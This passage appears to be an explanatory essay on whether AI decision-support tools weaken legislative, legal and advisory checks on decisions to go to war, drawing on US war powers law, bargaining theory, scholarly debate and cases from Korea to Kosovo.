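# Does AI decision support weaken the checks on going to war?

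## The checks on a decision for war, and where AI enters

A decision to go to war is a choice by a state's leaders to start using armed force against another state or group. Democracies have deliberative checks on that choice, which are steps that make leaders hear objections, give reasons or obtain consent before they use force. The internal checks, those within the executive, are intelligence assessment, military advice, legal review and dissent by advisers. The main external check is the legislature, which a government may have to consult or ask for a vote. Armed forces and intelligence agencies now use artificial intelligence to analyse threats, simulate battles and draft plans, all of which can inform the decision. Legal scholars and political scientists have been asking since at least 2018 whether such tools will weaken the checks.

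Most writing on military AI is about how to fight a war already under way, such as which building to strike or which vehicle to follow, rather than whether to start one. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, point out that international humanitarian law governs how armies fight, while the United Nations Charter governs whether a state may resort to force. They add that diplomats negotiating limits on military AI have dealt almost entirely with weapons and have hardly discussed the use of AI in deciding whether to fight.

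An autonomous weapon, once someone activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human action, whereas a decision-support system gives people predictions, options or recommendations and leaves the choice to them. Many of the newer decision-support systems run on language models such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, which are AI systems trained on text that answer questions and draft documents. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, use the standard term but caution that the word "support" implies that the software helps, when in many cases it seems to reduce the human role in the decision.

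Some cases fall in between. In *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018) expected some governments to let software answer a cyber attack with a counter-attack, because the exchange would be over before a person could approve it. Officials would then deliberate when they write the rules and switch the system on, perhaps months before any crisis. Decision support formally leaves every check in place, and the worry is how well those checks still work.

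### The steps before force, and what a tool could do at each

The steps are distinct, and AI affects each one differently. Governments do not take them in a fixed order, and in a crisis they take several at once.

Intelligence agencies estimate what an adversary is doing and whether it is about to attack. Deeks and colleagues thought machine learning could estimate how likely a given set of preparations is to end in an attack, though they doubted that enough usable historical data existed to train such a system. Such an estimate would carry legal weight. The UN Charter permits self-defence if an armed attack occurs, and many states and scholars extend this to imminent attacks, so a model's probability could become part of the case for striking first. But when attacks are rare, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that one alarming mobilisation in a hundred leads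 to an attack, and that a detector catches 95% of the real cases and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Only about one alarm in six would be real, yet a leader who hears "95% accurate" may take the alarm as near proof. The leader needs forecasts that are calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matches how often they come true.

Military planners turn a political aim into a few courses of action, each with an expected cost and duration. They test some of these in wargames, which are simulated conflicts where players make the decisions. Software can simulate the adversary, a role officers used to play, and a language model can draft many plans in the time a staff needs for one. Erskine and Miller summarise an optimistic article by the philosopher Karina Vold, who argues that AI could help commanders by limiting and ranking the possible courses of action. This helps tired people under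 pressure, but it also moves part of the choice into the software, because leaders choose from the options listed and don't consider those left out, such as a blockade or another month of talks.

Government lawyers then say whether the plan is lawful. In the United States, this is largely the job of the Office of Legal Counsel, a Justice Department office whose opinions bind the executive branch. *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran* (Anderson, 2026) explains that its lawyers consider, among other things, whether the operation's expected "nature, scope, and duration" make it a war that needs approval by Congress. AI can search precedents and draft the opinion, but it may have more influence through the forecasts of scope and duration that the lawyers have to rely on.

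Debate between advisers and the leader is the check that depends most on personalities. A language model could challenge the favoured plan harder than any subordinate would dare to, since it has no career to protect. It could also give the leader an answer the night before a meeting with advisers, making the meeting seem unnecessary. Much of the concern here is about automation bias, the tendency to check a machine's output less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. Accepting advice from a system that is usually right can still be sensible.

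The next check is consultation with the legislature, which does not always happen. Members and their staff could use AI to question the government's case, but the government decides which classified data and model outputs they see. If only the government has AI, its existing information advantage over the legislature grows.

Last, a government has to justify the war in public. Deeks and colleagues noted that a state relying on machine learning might be unable to explain its reasons, whereas earlier governments were only unwilling to. They also allowed that a system built to explain its recommendations could make the decision easier to defend. Erskine and Miller describe work by Sarah Logan on the documents bureaucracies produce as they deliberate, such as records of meetings, which later inquiries use to hold leaders to account. If software replaces these meetings, there may be no minutes.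 But a system that logs every query might leave a better record than an informal conversation, provided that someone keeps the logs and investigators can access them.

Erskine and Miller wrote in January 2026 that AI already contributed indirectly to decisions to start a war, through intelligence analysis. They called its direct use in those decisions speculative, but thought it imminent.

### Why constitutions divide the power

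A dictator can skip most of these steps, which is an advantage in an emergency. The framers of the US Constitution knew this argument. Their draft gave the legislature the power to "make" war. When they debated it on 17 August 1787, Charles Pinckney objected that the House of Representatives would be too large for such decisions and that the Senate would know more about foreign affairs. Pierce Butler wanted to give the power to the president, who he thought would make war only with the nation's support. James Madison and Elbridge Gerry moved to replace "make" with "declare", which left the executive free to repel sudden attacks. *The Debates in the Federal Convention of 1787* records that Roger Sherman wanted an executive able "to repel and not to commence war", and that Oliver Ellsworth thought it should be easier to get out of a war than into one.

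There are two reasons for this arrangement. The first concerns the executive's motives. *Checks and balances on war powers* (DePetris, 2021) quotes a 1798 letter to Thomas Jefferson in which Madison called the executive the branch "most interested in war, and most prone to it". The second concerns error, since a body that has to debate a question is more likely to notice what one person has missed. An accurate AI forecasting tool might reduce error, but it does nothing to restrain a leader who wants the war for his own reasons, and such a leader can use a persuasive analysis as readily as a sound one.

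Alexander Hamilton made the classic case for the executive in *The Federalist* No. 70, where he credited a single person with "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch". He was defending a one-man presidency, and in the same essay he wrote that quick decisions in a legislature do more harm than good, because disagreement makes legislators more careful. Later defenders of presidential war power have taken his argument for speed and secrecy further than he did. They still have a point, because missiles arrive in minutes and a government cannot debate a surprise raid in public beforehand.

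In Just Security's *How Congress Can End Trump’s Iran War and Prevent the Next One*, a group of former executive-branch lawyers conclude that a president needs to act alone for less than a week in an emergency. They use a New York University collection of the unclassified reports that presidents have sent to Congress since 1973. Nearly 40 of these describe actual or imminent hostilities with a protective purpose, such as answering a threat or rescuing citizens, and 30 of those operations ended within a day or two. Congress moved quickly where an attack led to a large war: it declared war on Japan the day after Pearl Harbor and authorised force three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The lawyers are arguing for reform, and the count depends on how presidents described their own operations, but the evidence suggests that the emergencies that cannot wait are mostly small. It does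 not address the argument from secrecy.

### The War Powers Resolution

Congress tried to set out this division of power in procedure in 1973, after Vietnam and over President Nixon's veto. The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* (2025) explains the law's requirements. The president must consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into actual or imminent hostilities. If he sends them without a declaration of war, he must report the circumstances, the legal authority and the estimated scope and duration to Congress within 48 hours. He must stop using them after 60 days unless Congress has authorised the action, has extended the period, or cannot meet because of an armed attack on the country. He can take up to 30 more days if he certifies that withdrawing the troops safely requires it.

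The War Powers Resolution requires the president to consult Congress before fighting starts, but it lets him judge when consultation is possible. Its other requirements apply only after fighting has started. The law limits the president's power to act alone to cases where the United States or its forces are attacked, and it says that it grants him no new authority. The Congressional Research Service notes that these provisions fit badly with some readers' view that the 60-day limit allows the president to fight for two months on any ground.

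Congress also gave itself a way to end a war early. Under section 5(c), the president must remove forces from unauthorised hostilities if Congress directs it by concurrent resolution, which both houses pass and which does not go to the president for signature. The House Manual's *Statutory Legislative Procedures* gives each house up to 15 days in committee and three more to reach a floor vote. The process can therefore take up to 36 days, which is longer than many planners expect a war to last.

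The U.S. Supreme Court's *INS v. Chadha* (1983), an immigration case, cast doubt on whether a concurrent resolution can bind the president. Jagdish Rai Chadha had overstayed a student visa. The immigration service suspended his deportation, but the House overruled it under a statute that let either house of Congress do so. The Court's majority held that an act which changes the legal rights and duties of people outside Congress is legislation, whatever Congress calls it, and so needs "passage by a majority of both Houses and presentment to the President". A concurrent resolution passes both houses but is not presented to the president.

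The ruling did not mention section 5(c) by name, and lawyers still argue over how far it reaches. Justice Powell, who agreed with the result on narrower grounds, observed that legislative vetoes ranged as far as the War Powers Resolution and hesitated to condemn them all on the strength of one unusual case. Just Security's lawyers cite Michael Glennon's argument that the Court could treat war differently, since there Congress exercises a power the Constitution expressly gives it. The campaign group Demand Progress holds that Congress wrote section 5(c) precisely to bind the president. Anderson reports the conventional view, that the section is probably unconstitutional, and adds that nobody had ever litigated it. When both houses first passed such a resolution, against the Iran war in June 2026, the White House said it had ["no significance"](S16)

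, as ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026) reported.

Congress responded to *Chadha* in 1983 with a faster Senate procedure for joint resolutions, which bind the president but which he can veto. Both houses passed such measures in 2019 and 2020, President Trump vetoed them, and the Senate failed to override him. A president who starts a war therefore needs only a third of one chamber, plus one vote, to continue it against Congress's wishes, unless Congress cuts off the money. The majority in *Chadha* had defended slow procedure by saying that the framers "ranked other values higher than efficiency". Slow procedure protects the public from hasty laws, but once a president has begun to fight, it makes it harder for Congress to stop him.

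### Germany and Britain

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in July 1994 that the government needs the consent of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, for any armed deployment, and in principle needs it beforehand. A 2005 act requires the government's request to state the mission, the area, the maximum number of troops, the planned duration and the cost. The Bundestag can approve or reject the request, and can later withdraw its consent. In an emergency the government may deploy troops first, but must then request consent immediately. For small deployments it may use a simplified procedure, in which the request counts as approved unless enough members demand a vote.

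Britain relies on custom, since no statute requires a vote before the prime minister commits forces under the royal prerogative, the powers that ministers exercise in the Crown's name. After the Commons voted on Iraq in 2003, a convention developed that members should be able to debate military action beforehand except in an emergency. The government's Cabinet Manual acknowledged it in 2011. In August 2013 the Commons rejected action in Syria by 285 votes to 272, and David Cameron accepted the result. In April 2018 Theresa May ordered strikes on Syria without a prior vote, citing the need for speed and secrecy.

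AI output can affect the three systems in different ways. A forecast that the fighting will be short and light can help a US president avoid asking Congress. A warning that there is no time for a debate in Parliament can release a British prime minister from the convention of holding one. In Germany, the government includes its forecast of the fighting in its request to the Bundestag, where members can dispute it, but a vote is still required outside the emergency and small-deployment rules.

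### Three suspected routes of harm

Critics suspect AI of weakening the checks by leaving less time, by breeding optimism, and by reducing the number of people with a say.

Objections take time to form. An analyst doubts a source, a lawyer asks for another day, or an ally calls. If software produces the assessment and the plan within an hour, leaders may decide before any of this happens, particularly if they believe the adversary has equally fast tools. But they could instead spend the hours they save debating the decision, in which case the software would strengthen the check.

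Forecasts can make leaders too optimistic about a war. A simulation can count aircraft and missiles more easily than it can predict how a population will behave after its government falls, so it may make the opening of a war, which is easier to measure, look like the whole war. The people who want the plan may also choose the assumptions. When both sides expect to do well, a condition called mutual optimism, no peaceful bargain satisfies both. A well-calibrated tool would counter this by showing at least one side that its expectations are wrong.

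A leader who can question an AI model directly needs fewer people in the room, and each person left out is one fewer who might object, delay the decision or resign. The legislature can be left out too. In the United States, the legal test for whether a president needs Congress's approval considers the expected scope and duration of the fighting, so an optimistic forecast can both make a war more attractive and give the president a reason not to ask Congress.

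### What would show that AI is the cause

The effect of AI on a decision for war is the difference between what leaders do with the tool and what the same leaders would have done in the same crisis without it. Presidents started fighting in Panama in 1989, Kosovo in 1999 and Libya in 2011 without a vote in Congress, all before modern language models existed, so another war without a vote is not evidence that AI had an effect. A wrong machine forecast is not evidence either if the human staff would have made the same mistake.

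To show convincingly that AI weakened the checks on a particular war, researchers would need records or testimony that an AI output reached the people deciding, that it differed from the advice they would otherwise have had, and that someone then dropped an objection, a meeting or a vote because of it. Drafts written before and after staff consulted the tool would be especially useful. Experiments can isolate the effect of AI advice by randomly choosing which participants receive it, though the participants have usually never had to order an attack. Comparing how fast governments decided before and after they adopted AI can mislead, because governments turn to fast tools in urgent crises, when they would have decided quickly anyway.

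AI-supported decisions should be compared with how officials actually decide, not with an ideal debate. Deeks and colleagues questioned whether senior officials weighing the use of force review risks in the detail that is routine in health care. If the real alternative is a hunch and a short meeting, even a mediocre model that gives explicit probabilities might raise the standard. Outsiders will often be unable to tell whether it did. Nadibaidze and colleagues found that it is hard to establish a system's role in a given use of force without privileged access, so a public record that never mentions AI is poor evidence that nobody used it.

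## Theory: how AI advice could weaken or strengthen deliberation

Public records contain little about how leaders use AI when they consider going to war, so much of the debate rests on argument. Most of the arguments depend on assumptions about how leaders behave, some of which are easier to see with numbers.

### What a government does with the time it saves

Suppose a government needs 72 hours to plan an attack, 24 hours for its lawyers to review the plan and 48 hours to consult the legislature. If these steps happen one after another, the attack can begin after 144 hours, or six days. The armed forces then acquire software that cuts planning to 4 hours. These figures are invented, but faster planning is realistic. In *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025) examines COA-GPT, an experimental planning system, and expects such tools to speed up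 planning and generate several courses of action.

The government now has 68 spare hours. It can attack at hour 76, or it can keep the original date and give the legislature 116 hours instead of 48. The software is the same in both cases, so how long the legislature gets depends on who or what sets the date.

Sometimes the adversary sets the deadline. Suppose intelligence agencies expect an enemy strike at hour 100. Without the software, the full process overruns by 44 hours, and consultation is the easiest step to cut because launching the aircraft doesn't require the legislature's help. With the software, the whole process finishes a day early, leaving time for consultation. But the adversary may have similar software. If the government therefore expects the strike at hour 40, the process overruns by 36 hours, almost as much as the original 44. Erskine and Miller worry about such acceleration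 because faster decision cycles can reduce human oversight and give more weight to the software's calculations.

In a war of choice, the leader sets the date and decides how to use the spare hours. A law guaranteeing the legislature 48 hours would protect that time but would not give the legislature any of the 68 spare hours.

Faster planning also changes who appears to be causing the delay. In the original schedule, legal review and consultation take up half of the six days. After planning is cut to 4 hours, they take up 72 of the 76 hours, or about 95%. An impatient official who used to blame the planners will now blame the lawyers and the legislators. The change is greater if the three steps run at the same time. Consultation then delays nobody at first, because planning takes longer, but when planning takes only 4 hours, everyone has to wait for the legislature.

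The schedule leaves out some unplanned deliberation. During three days of planning, a new intelligence report may arrive, the adversary may make an offer, or a planner may notice that there is no plan for the second week. The military ethicist Neil Renic argues for deliberately keeping some room for such deliberation. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, compares an over-optimised decision process to the just-in-time supply chains that failed during the COVID-19 pandemic, which were efficient until conditions changed. Software that drafts one plan in 4 hours can also draft ten, which would leave lawyers who still have 24 hours less than two and a half hours for each.

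However, extra time does not guarantee debate. The United States and Britain prepared openly for months before invading Iraq in 2003, yet they still acted on mistaken intelligence about its weapons. The argument from time depends on some people using the hours to object and somebody senior listening. If neither would happen, gaining or losing 68 hours would make little difference.

### When both sides expect to do well

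Many political scientists treat war as a failure of bargaining, following James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fighting destroys things that both sides value, so there should be some settlement that both would prefer to a war with the same expected result. One reason they sometimes fail to reach it is that both expect to do well in a war.

Suppose states A and B dispute a territory, and count its whole value as 1. If they fight, the winner takes all of it. A puts its own chance of winning at pA, and B puts its own chance at pB. Each expects the war to cost it something, cA for A and cB for B, measured as a share of the territory's value. To A, then, war is worth pA − cA, and A will refuse any settlement that gives it less. B will refuse anything less than pB − cB. If the two minimums add up to more than 1, no division of the territory satisfies both. Rearranged, the condition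 is:

pA + pB > 1 + cA + cB

The table gives five invented cases. The last column shows how much of the territory is left to bargain over after each side has received its minimum.

| Case | pA | pB | cA | cB | A's minimum | B's minimum | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| A more confident of winning | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
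| A expects a cheaper war | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Some of both | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.40 | −0.01 |
| Both accept one forecast | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

At the starting point, the two sides are already too optimistic, since their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to 1.1, but the expected cost of fighting still leaves room for a deal. If an AI forecast raises A's confidence to 0.75, no deal is possible. If the forecast instead lowers A's expected cost, the range of acceptable deals shrinks but doesn't disappear. With these numbers, even if A expected war to cost it nothing, exactly one division would be acceptable to both sides, 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B. Lower costs alone could rule out a deal only if A's leader gained from the fighting itself, perhaps in popularity at home. The fourth case is probably the most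 realistic, because a forecast of a quick victory usually implies both better odds and lower costs. Neither change in that row would prevent a deal by itself, but together they do.

An AI tool can have this effect without being biased towards optimism. Suppose A's true chance is 0.6, and the tool is right on average but imprecise, giving 0.45 half the time and 0.75 the other half. A settles after a low estimate, but no bargain is possible after a high one, so errors that cancel out on average would still rule out peace half the time. An inquiry into any war that followed would find an over-optimistic forecast. Human estimates are imprecise too, so the tool makes things worse only if its errors are larger than the staff's or if leaders discount its estimates less.

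There are reasons to expect large errors in AI advice. In *Technology and tactics*, Assaad and Williams (2026) imagine a decision-support system in which some models monitor sensors for departures from peacetime patterns, some search intelligence and media reports for anything unusual, and others recommend strategies. The models that recommend strategies are trained partly on data collected and labelled for civilian purposes in peacetime. Such data do not show how an adversary behaves when preparing for war, so the advice is likely to be least reliable when the leader needs it most. An error in one component can spread to the rest, and staff may struggle to trace it. Reports also arrive with different delays, so the system's picture of the present may mix information from different times.

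Engineers would normally find such faults by testing, but no one can realistically test advice about starting a particular war before the war starts. Assaad and Williams conclude that leaders may become overconfident or adopt an unsuitable plan. They also consider that leaders may trust an opaque system too little and ignore it. But their argument gives no reason to expect the errors to be optimistic. Faced with an unfamiliar mobilisation, a model could just as easily overestimate the enemy, which might deter an attack or provoke a pre-emptive one. They make a better case that the advice would be unreliable than that it would favour war. A bias towards war would have to come from somewhere else, such as officials who choose the assumptions or rerun the model until they like the answer.

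Accurate forecasts can also prevent wars, as the last row of the table shows. If both sides accept that A has a 55% chance of winning and B has 45%, their chances add up to 1, and the room for a deal equals the combined cost of fighting. The same is true of any forecast they share, so long as war costs something. But if only one side has the better forecast, it can make war more likely. Suppose the 0.75 in the second row is correct and B is deceiving itself when it estimates its own chance at 0.5. A's new tool has then corrected an estimate that was too low, and in doing so has removed the only available bargains. A could show B the forecast, but B would suspect a bluff, and proving it might require A to reveal the surprise attack on which the forecast depends.

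In *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay object to the whole explanation. When A sees that B is also willing to fight, A should infer that B has encouraging information of its own, and should lower its estimate of how well it would do. B should do the same. Fey and Ramsay show that two sides cannot both keep choosing to fight out of optimism if they are rational, start from the same background beliefs, and can each avoid war by settling.

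Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar reply in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationale for War* (2011) that the result depends on assuming that either side can secure peace by itself. But a state can attack a neighbour that would rather have settled. In the standard model, one side makes a demand and the other accepts it or fights. The side making the demand doesn't know exactly how strong its opponent is, so it may demand a lot and risk refusal. Optimism on both sides can then produce war even between rational leaders.

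The reply is persuasive for the decisions at issue here, since leaders who start wars rarely need the other side's consent. But in Fey and Ramsay's account, leaders avoid war by treating the enemy's resolve as evidence, and AI advice could weaken that habit. A leader who takes the computer's estimate of 0.75 as fact may conclude that an enemy who stands firm is foolish. A tool that lowered its estimate when the enemy stood firm, and showed why, would encourage the leader to treat that resolve as evidence.

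The model treats each state as one decision-maker who suffers the war's losses, but a leader may get the credit while other people do the fighting. It also assumes that both sides will keep an agreement. If A expects B to be much stronger in five years and to break the agreement then, A may attack now even though both agree on each side's chances of winning today. No forecasting tool would remove that motive.

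### Who still has a say

The bargaining model leaves out the people around the leader, who are the subject of much of the legal writing on AI. *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025) discusses Ashley Deeks's book of the same name. Governments keep much of their national security work secret so that adversaries won't learn of it, but secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether officials are acting lawfully and competently, to make them give reasons and to hold them responsible. Governments are now using machine learning systems in this secret work, and often even the engineers who built a system cannot explain how it reached a result. The "double black box" is the combination of this secrecy and systems that are hard to explain. Even if a congressional committee gets past the secrecy and questions the official in charge, the official may not know how the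 system reached its result.

Alan Rozenshtein, who interviewed Deeks, objected that people are opaque too, and often give false reasons for their choices without realising it. Deeks answered that Congress can summon a cabinet secretary, ask follow-up questions and work towards the truth, which might be harder with a machine. She added that software can produce an explanation that sounds right but has nothing to do with how it reached the result.

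For many purposes, a good track record can adequately replace an explanation. Deeks suggests that Congress could make an agency stop using a tool until it reached a certain level of accuracy. That could work for a system that identifies missile sites, because its errors come to light and can be counted. But decisions to go to war are too few and too different to yield a useful error rate. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026), in *Integrators at war*, point out that bad advice on whether to fight is almost impossible to prove wrong. If a government strikes first because software classified troop movements as preparation for an attack, nobody will find out whether the attack was coming. The same is true of a human analyst's advice, but a committee can at least examine the analyst's reasoning.

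The double black box also matters only if outsiders are trying to scrutinize the decision. If a president already attacks without asking Congress, opaque software does little to further reduce Congress's influence before the war, though it may weaken an investigation afterwards.

Deeks (2020), in *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?*, makes the stronger claim that cyber defences that act without a person's approval could bring two states to the edge of armed conflict before any legislator had heard of the exchange between them. One US system inspects three million packets (small units of network traffic) every second. The National Security Agency reportedly developed, or tried to develop, a system that would also launch counter-attacks automatically. Legislatures already struggle to follow small, hidden operations, and autonomous systems would give them no chance to object.

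This argument depends on the exchange becoming a war, and Deeks acknowledged in 2020 that very few known cyber operations had caused enough damage to count as a use of force. In most cases a person would still have to decide to escalate to bombs and missiles, which would give the legislature another chance to deliberate. By then, however, its members would be asking how to respond to an attack instead of whether to start a conflict.

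Legislators could also act earlier, when officials write the rules that the software follows. An experiment discussed by Rozenshtein and colleagues shows how much those rules can affect the outcome. Lisa Shay and colleagues divided 52 programmers into three groups and had them write code to enforce a speed limit. One group followed the letter of the law, another its intent, and the third a detailed specification. On the same driving data, the three groups' programs issued very different numbers of tickets, because the programmers had to decide questions such as whether a few seconds of speeding counted. Programmers would have far more to decide if they were coding the conditions for retaliating against a foreign state.

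AI may also shift influence within the executive. Deeks expected autonomous cyber tools to shift deliberation and oversight from foreign, intelligence and justice ministries to defence ministries. Five years later, she predicted more generally that AI would strengthen the Defense Department and the CIA at the expense of the Treasury, Justice and State departments. If she is right, the diplomats and lawyers most likely to object to a war would lose influence to the agencies that would fight it. She called her prediction a hypothesis for which she had no direct evidence. Rozenshtein doubted it, arguing that AI is as well suited to analysing foreign relations as to anything the Pentagon does. Deeks replied that the Defense Department had started earlier and would adopt the riskier tools first. The advantage she predicted may therefore be temporary, because other departments could catch up.

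People who argue that AI concentrates power in a leader also tend to assume that the leader relies on a single tool. Erskine and Miller think this is unlikely in the United States, whose intelligence community has 18 organisations that often cooperate badly. Each may build its own systems, so a president could receive several conflicting AI assessments during a crisis. Erskine and Miller see this as an extra source of confusion, but it could equally preserve disagreement that a single forecast would hide, provided the systems differ substantially.

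Müller and colleagues point out that the usual accounts leave out "integrators", the people who fit a system into an organisation's existing procedures. They include project managers, lawyers and interface designers, and their choices shape which results a leader sees and how easily anyone can query those results. A leader who consults software instead of advisers therefore still depends on other people's judgement, but those people are not in the room and may not know what question the leader is asking.

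### What the institution learns and what it records

Some of the damage might become visible only after several decisions. Erskine and Miller summarise an argument by Toni Erskine and the sociologist Jenny Davis that AI tools embedded throughout a government would make it less able to learn from its own conduct. A state learns, in their sense, when it reviews what it did and changes its procedures, so that the lesson outlasts the officials involved. Their example is Britain's inquiry into the Iraq war, which examined how the government had reached its decision and set out lessons for later ones.

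Erskine and Davis see four obstacles to this. New tools reroute information and break up established lines of responsibility. Opaque outputs leave gaps in an inquiry's account of what happened. Deference to the software can become official procedure, for instance when a department shortens the time for checking a forecast and later drops the check. Models trained on past data favour what states have done before, which makes a new course harder to imagine. A state that cannot review its decisions will also respond less to foreign criticism of them, and so may be less restrained the next time.

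The argument assumes that states learn reasonably well now. Britain's inquiry began six years after the invasion and took another seven to report, and Erskine and Davis don't claim the inquiry will prevent another such war. Their point about opacity is also weaker than it looks. If officials keep the version of the model they used and the data they gave it, investigators can change one input, run the model again and see whether the recommendation changes, which they can't do with a former minister. Of the four obstacles, the gradual removal of checks seems the most serious, because it requires no technical failure. After a run of good forecasts, each cut looks reasonable, so officials can end up without a review even if nobody decides to abolish it.

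Sarah Logan (2026) examines the documents that make such inquiries possible. She describes a "gap in documentary capacity" as the central difficulty in holding governments to account for wars that AI helped them choose. In her view, much of the effort to make AI accountable tries to remove uncertainty by producing more documentation. As an example of another approach, she points to the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which used new forms of evidence to assign responsibility without bureaucratic paperwork or complete certainty.

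Records act as a check before a war because people expect someone to read them. An adviser who thinks a plan is reckless can have the objection recorded in the minutes, and a minister who overrules it knows that the minutes exist. International prosecutors might eventually work out who was responsible, but a trial years later would not directly stop the war or give the adviser the same protection at the time. Logs of a leader's exchanges with an AI model would be an imperfect replacement for minutes. They would show what the leader asked and what the model answered, but not whether the leader believed the answer or who would have disagreed if asked.

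### False confidence or better judgement

Renic worries most about the judgement of the people who remain. He considers an old question in the ethics of war, whether a war has a reasonable prospect of success, and a more recent one, whether a limited strike is likely to escalate. He thinks software that calculates probabilities is dangerous because it seems well suited to answering both. It can count equipment, money and territory, but morale, will and luck also decide wars. Gallitelli similarly warns against relying on what can be measured, and both cite Vietnam, where American officials tracked enemy dead while the war went badly.

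Renic goes further and argues that AI would lead people away from the right questions. His best example is NATO's 2011 intervention in Libya. NATO's military superiority over Muammar Gaddafi's forces was never in doubt, and he expects a capable AI system would have confirmed it. The more important question was what would happen to Libya afterwards, and the country collapsed. In the terms of the bargaining model, a forecast of pA can be accurate even if nobody has decided what counts as winning.

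But the governments that intervened in Libya made this mistake without a modern AI adviser. Renic concedes that the human record is dismal, and that anger, fear and revenge have started many wars. His argument therefore holds only if leaders who are given a precise number ask fewer questions about the aftermath than leaders who are not. That is plausible, but the Libya case is not evidence for it. An official could also ask a language model what might go wrong in the year after a regime falls, a question that a group committed to the plan may avoid.

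He also fears "action bias", a preference for acting over doing nothing. Football goalkeepers show it when they dive for penalties they might have stopped by standing still. Working with AI systems could strengthen this bias by getting people used to approving whatever comes next. His evidence comes from Gaza, where staff reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target that an Israeli system had selected. He admits that the parallel is imperfect. Leaders should be less likely to approve a war out of habit, because few of them decide on more than a handful, whereas staff approve targets by the hundred. A simpler cause of action bias may be the request itself. If staff ask a planning tool for courses of action, it will list actions, unless somebody insists that it include waiting as an option, with its own forecast.

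Karina Vold is more hopeful about how AI could help the senior commanders who advise political leaders and who rely heavily on intuition when time is short. As Erskine and Miller explain, AI could rank courses of action for these commanders, help them picture more clearly how each might unfold, and help them cope with exhaustion and stress. People often credit such tools with widening a leader's options. In Vold's proposal, the software searches through more combinations of terrain, weather and forces than a staff could, but the commander sees only a short list.

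The benefit depends on how varied the search is. According to an Air Force Research Laboratory paper described by Defense One (2026), language models can make their users think more alike by reinforcing dominant styles and pushing aside other ways of reasoning. A model could then produce a hundred plans that are all variations on the same air campaign. If several agencies used the same underlying model, a president might also mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. Staff could check whether the model's list of plans is too narrow by comparing it with one people drew up before consulting the model.

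Vold's argument about fatigue is stronger, because tired people do make worse decisions and the remedy doesn't require anyone to predict a war. Wearable devices can already detect poor sleep and stress, and software could take over some of the work that keeps staff awake. But monitoring only helps if a commander agrees to it and is willing to rest when it shows a problem, and if the crisis allows it. Saving labour can also backfire if the government then expects the same exhausted people to decide sooner. Vold doesn't recommend that governments adopt any of these tools. She only aims to show that they have benefits to weigh against the risks.

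She and Renic disagree less than they seem to, because a commander could get better advice on how to defeat an army while the political leader thinks less about whether defeating it would achieve anything. Researchers could test this by giving the same crisis to groups of officials with and without an AI forecast of victory, and counting how often each group asks what would happen after the fighting.

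## Legal opinions and past practice: how presidents came to act without a vote

American presidents were starting wars without a vote in Congress decades before they had AI to advise them. Over the same period, government lawyers developed a test for when a president needs that vote. The test depends on how long and how dangerous officials expect the fighting to be, and planning software produces forecasts of both.

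### From Korea to Libya

Justice Department lawyers conceded in 1980 that someone might have argued successfully, early in the country's history, that presidents could direct only wars Congress had declared. After the Korean War, that argument was unlikely to succeed.

North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950. Within two days, before the UN Security Council had authorised force, President Truman ordered air and naval forces to help the South. He committed ground troops on 30 June. South Korea's army was collapsing, so he had good reason to hurry, but urgency explains the lack of a vote only for the first week. Congress was in session, and Truman met its leaders on 27 June. The law professor Matthew Waxman (2024), in *War Powers Reform*, thinks Congress would almost certainly have approved. An essay on the history website Bunk attributes Truman's decision to continue without a vote to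 politics, and Secretary of State Dean Acheson did advise him not to ask for one. Optimism about a quick victory mattered more in the autumn, when General Douglas MacArthur, advancing north, assured Truman that organised resistance would end by Thanksgiving.

The executive branch defended the Korean War by listing nearly a hundred earlier occasions when presidents had used force without a vote in Congress, all of them much smaller. Truman accepted a reporter's description of the war as a "police action". The war killed nearly 40,000 Americans and, according to the Bunk essay, two to three million people in all.

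Congress did vote on the use of force in August 1964, but it did little to verify the reports it was acting on. On 2 August North Vietnamese boats attacked the US destroyer Maddox in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two days later the Maddox and a second destroyer reported another attack. Within hours the commander on the scene cabled that many of the reported contacts looked doubtful and suggested a full evaluation before any further action. President Johnson ordered air strikes that night. On 7 August the House voted 416 to 0, and the Senate 88 to 2, to let him take "all necessary measures" to repel attacks on US forces and to prevent further aggression. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency, later concluded from the agency's intercepts that the second attack never happened.

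Haste explains much of this, since a week of questions might have exposed the doubts. But the haste was partly a choice. Johnson's staff had drafted a resolution that spring, and with an election three months away he wanted to look firm without seeming to want a wider war. Optimism also contributed. Senator J. William Fulbright, who managed the resolution in the Senate, told colleagues that landing large armies was the last thing anyone would want, while admitting that the wording allowed it. Better analysis would not obviously have helped, because software that flagged the sonar readings as doubtful would have repeated what the commander had already told Washington.

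NATO had been threatening Serbia over Kosovo since October 1998, so nobody could claim surprise when air strikes began on 24 March 1999. The Senate had approved them the day before by 58 votes to 41. Five weeks later, the House tied 213 to 213 on the Senate's resolution and rejected both a declaration of war and a withdrawal. President Clinton continued the bombing. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright had said on the first day that she expected success within a relatively short time, but the campaign lasted 78 days, well past the 60-day limit in the War Powers Resolution.

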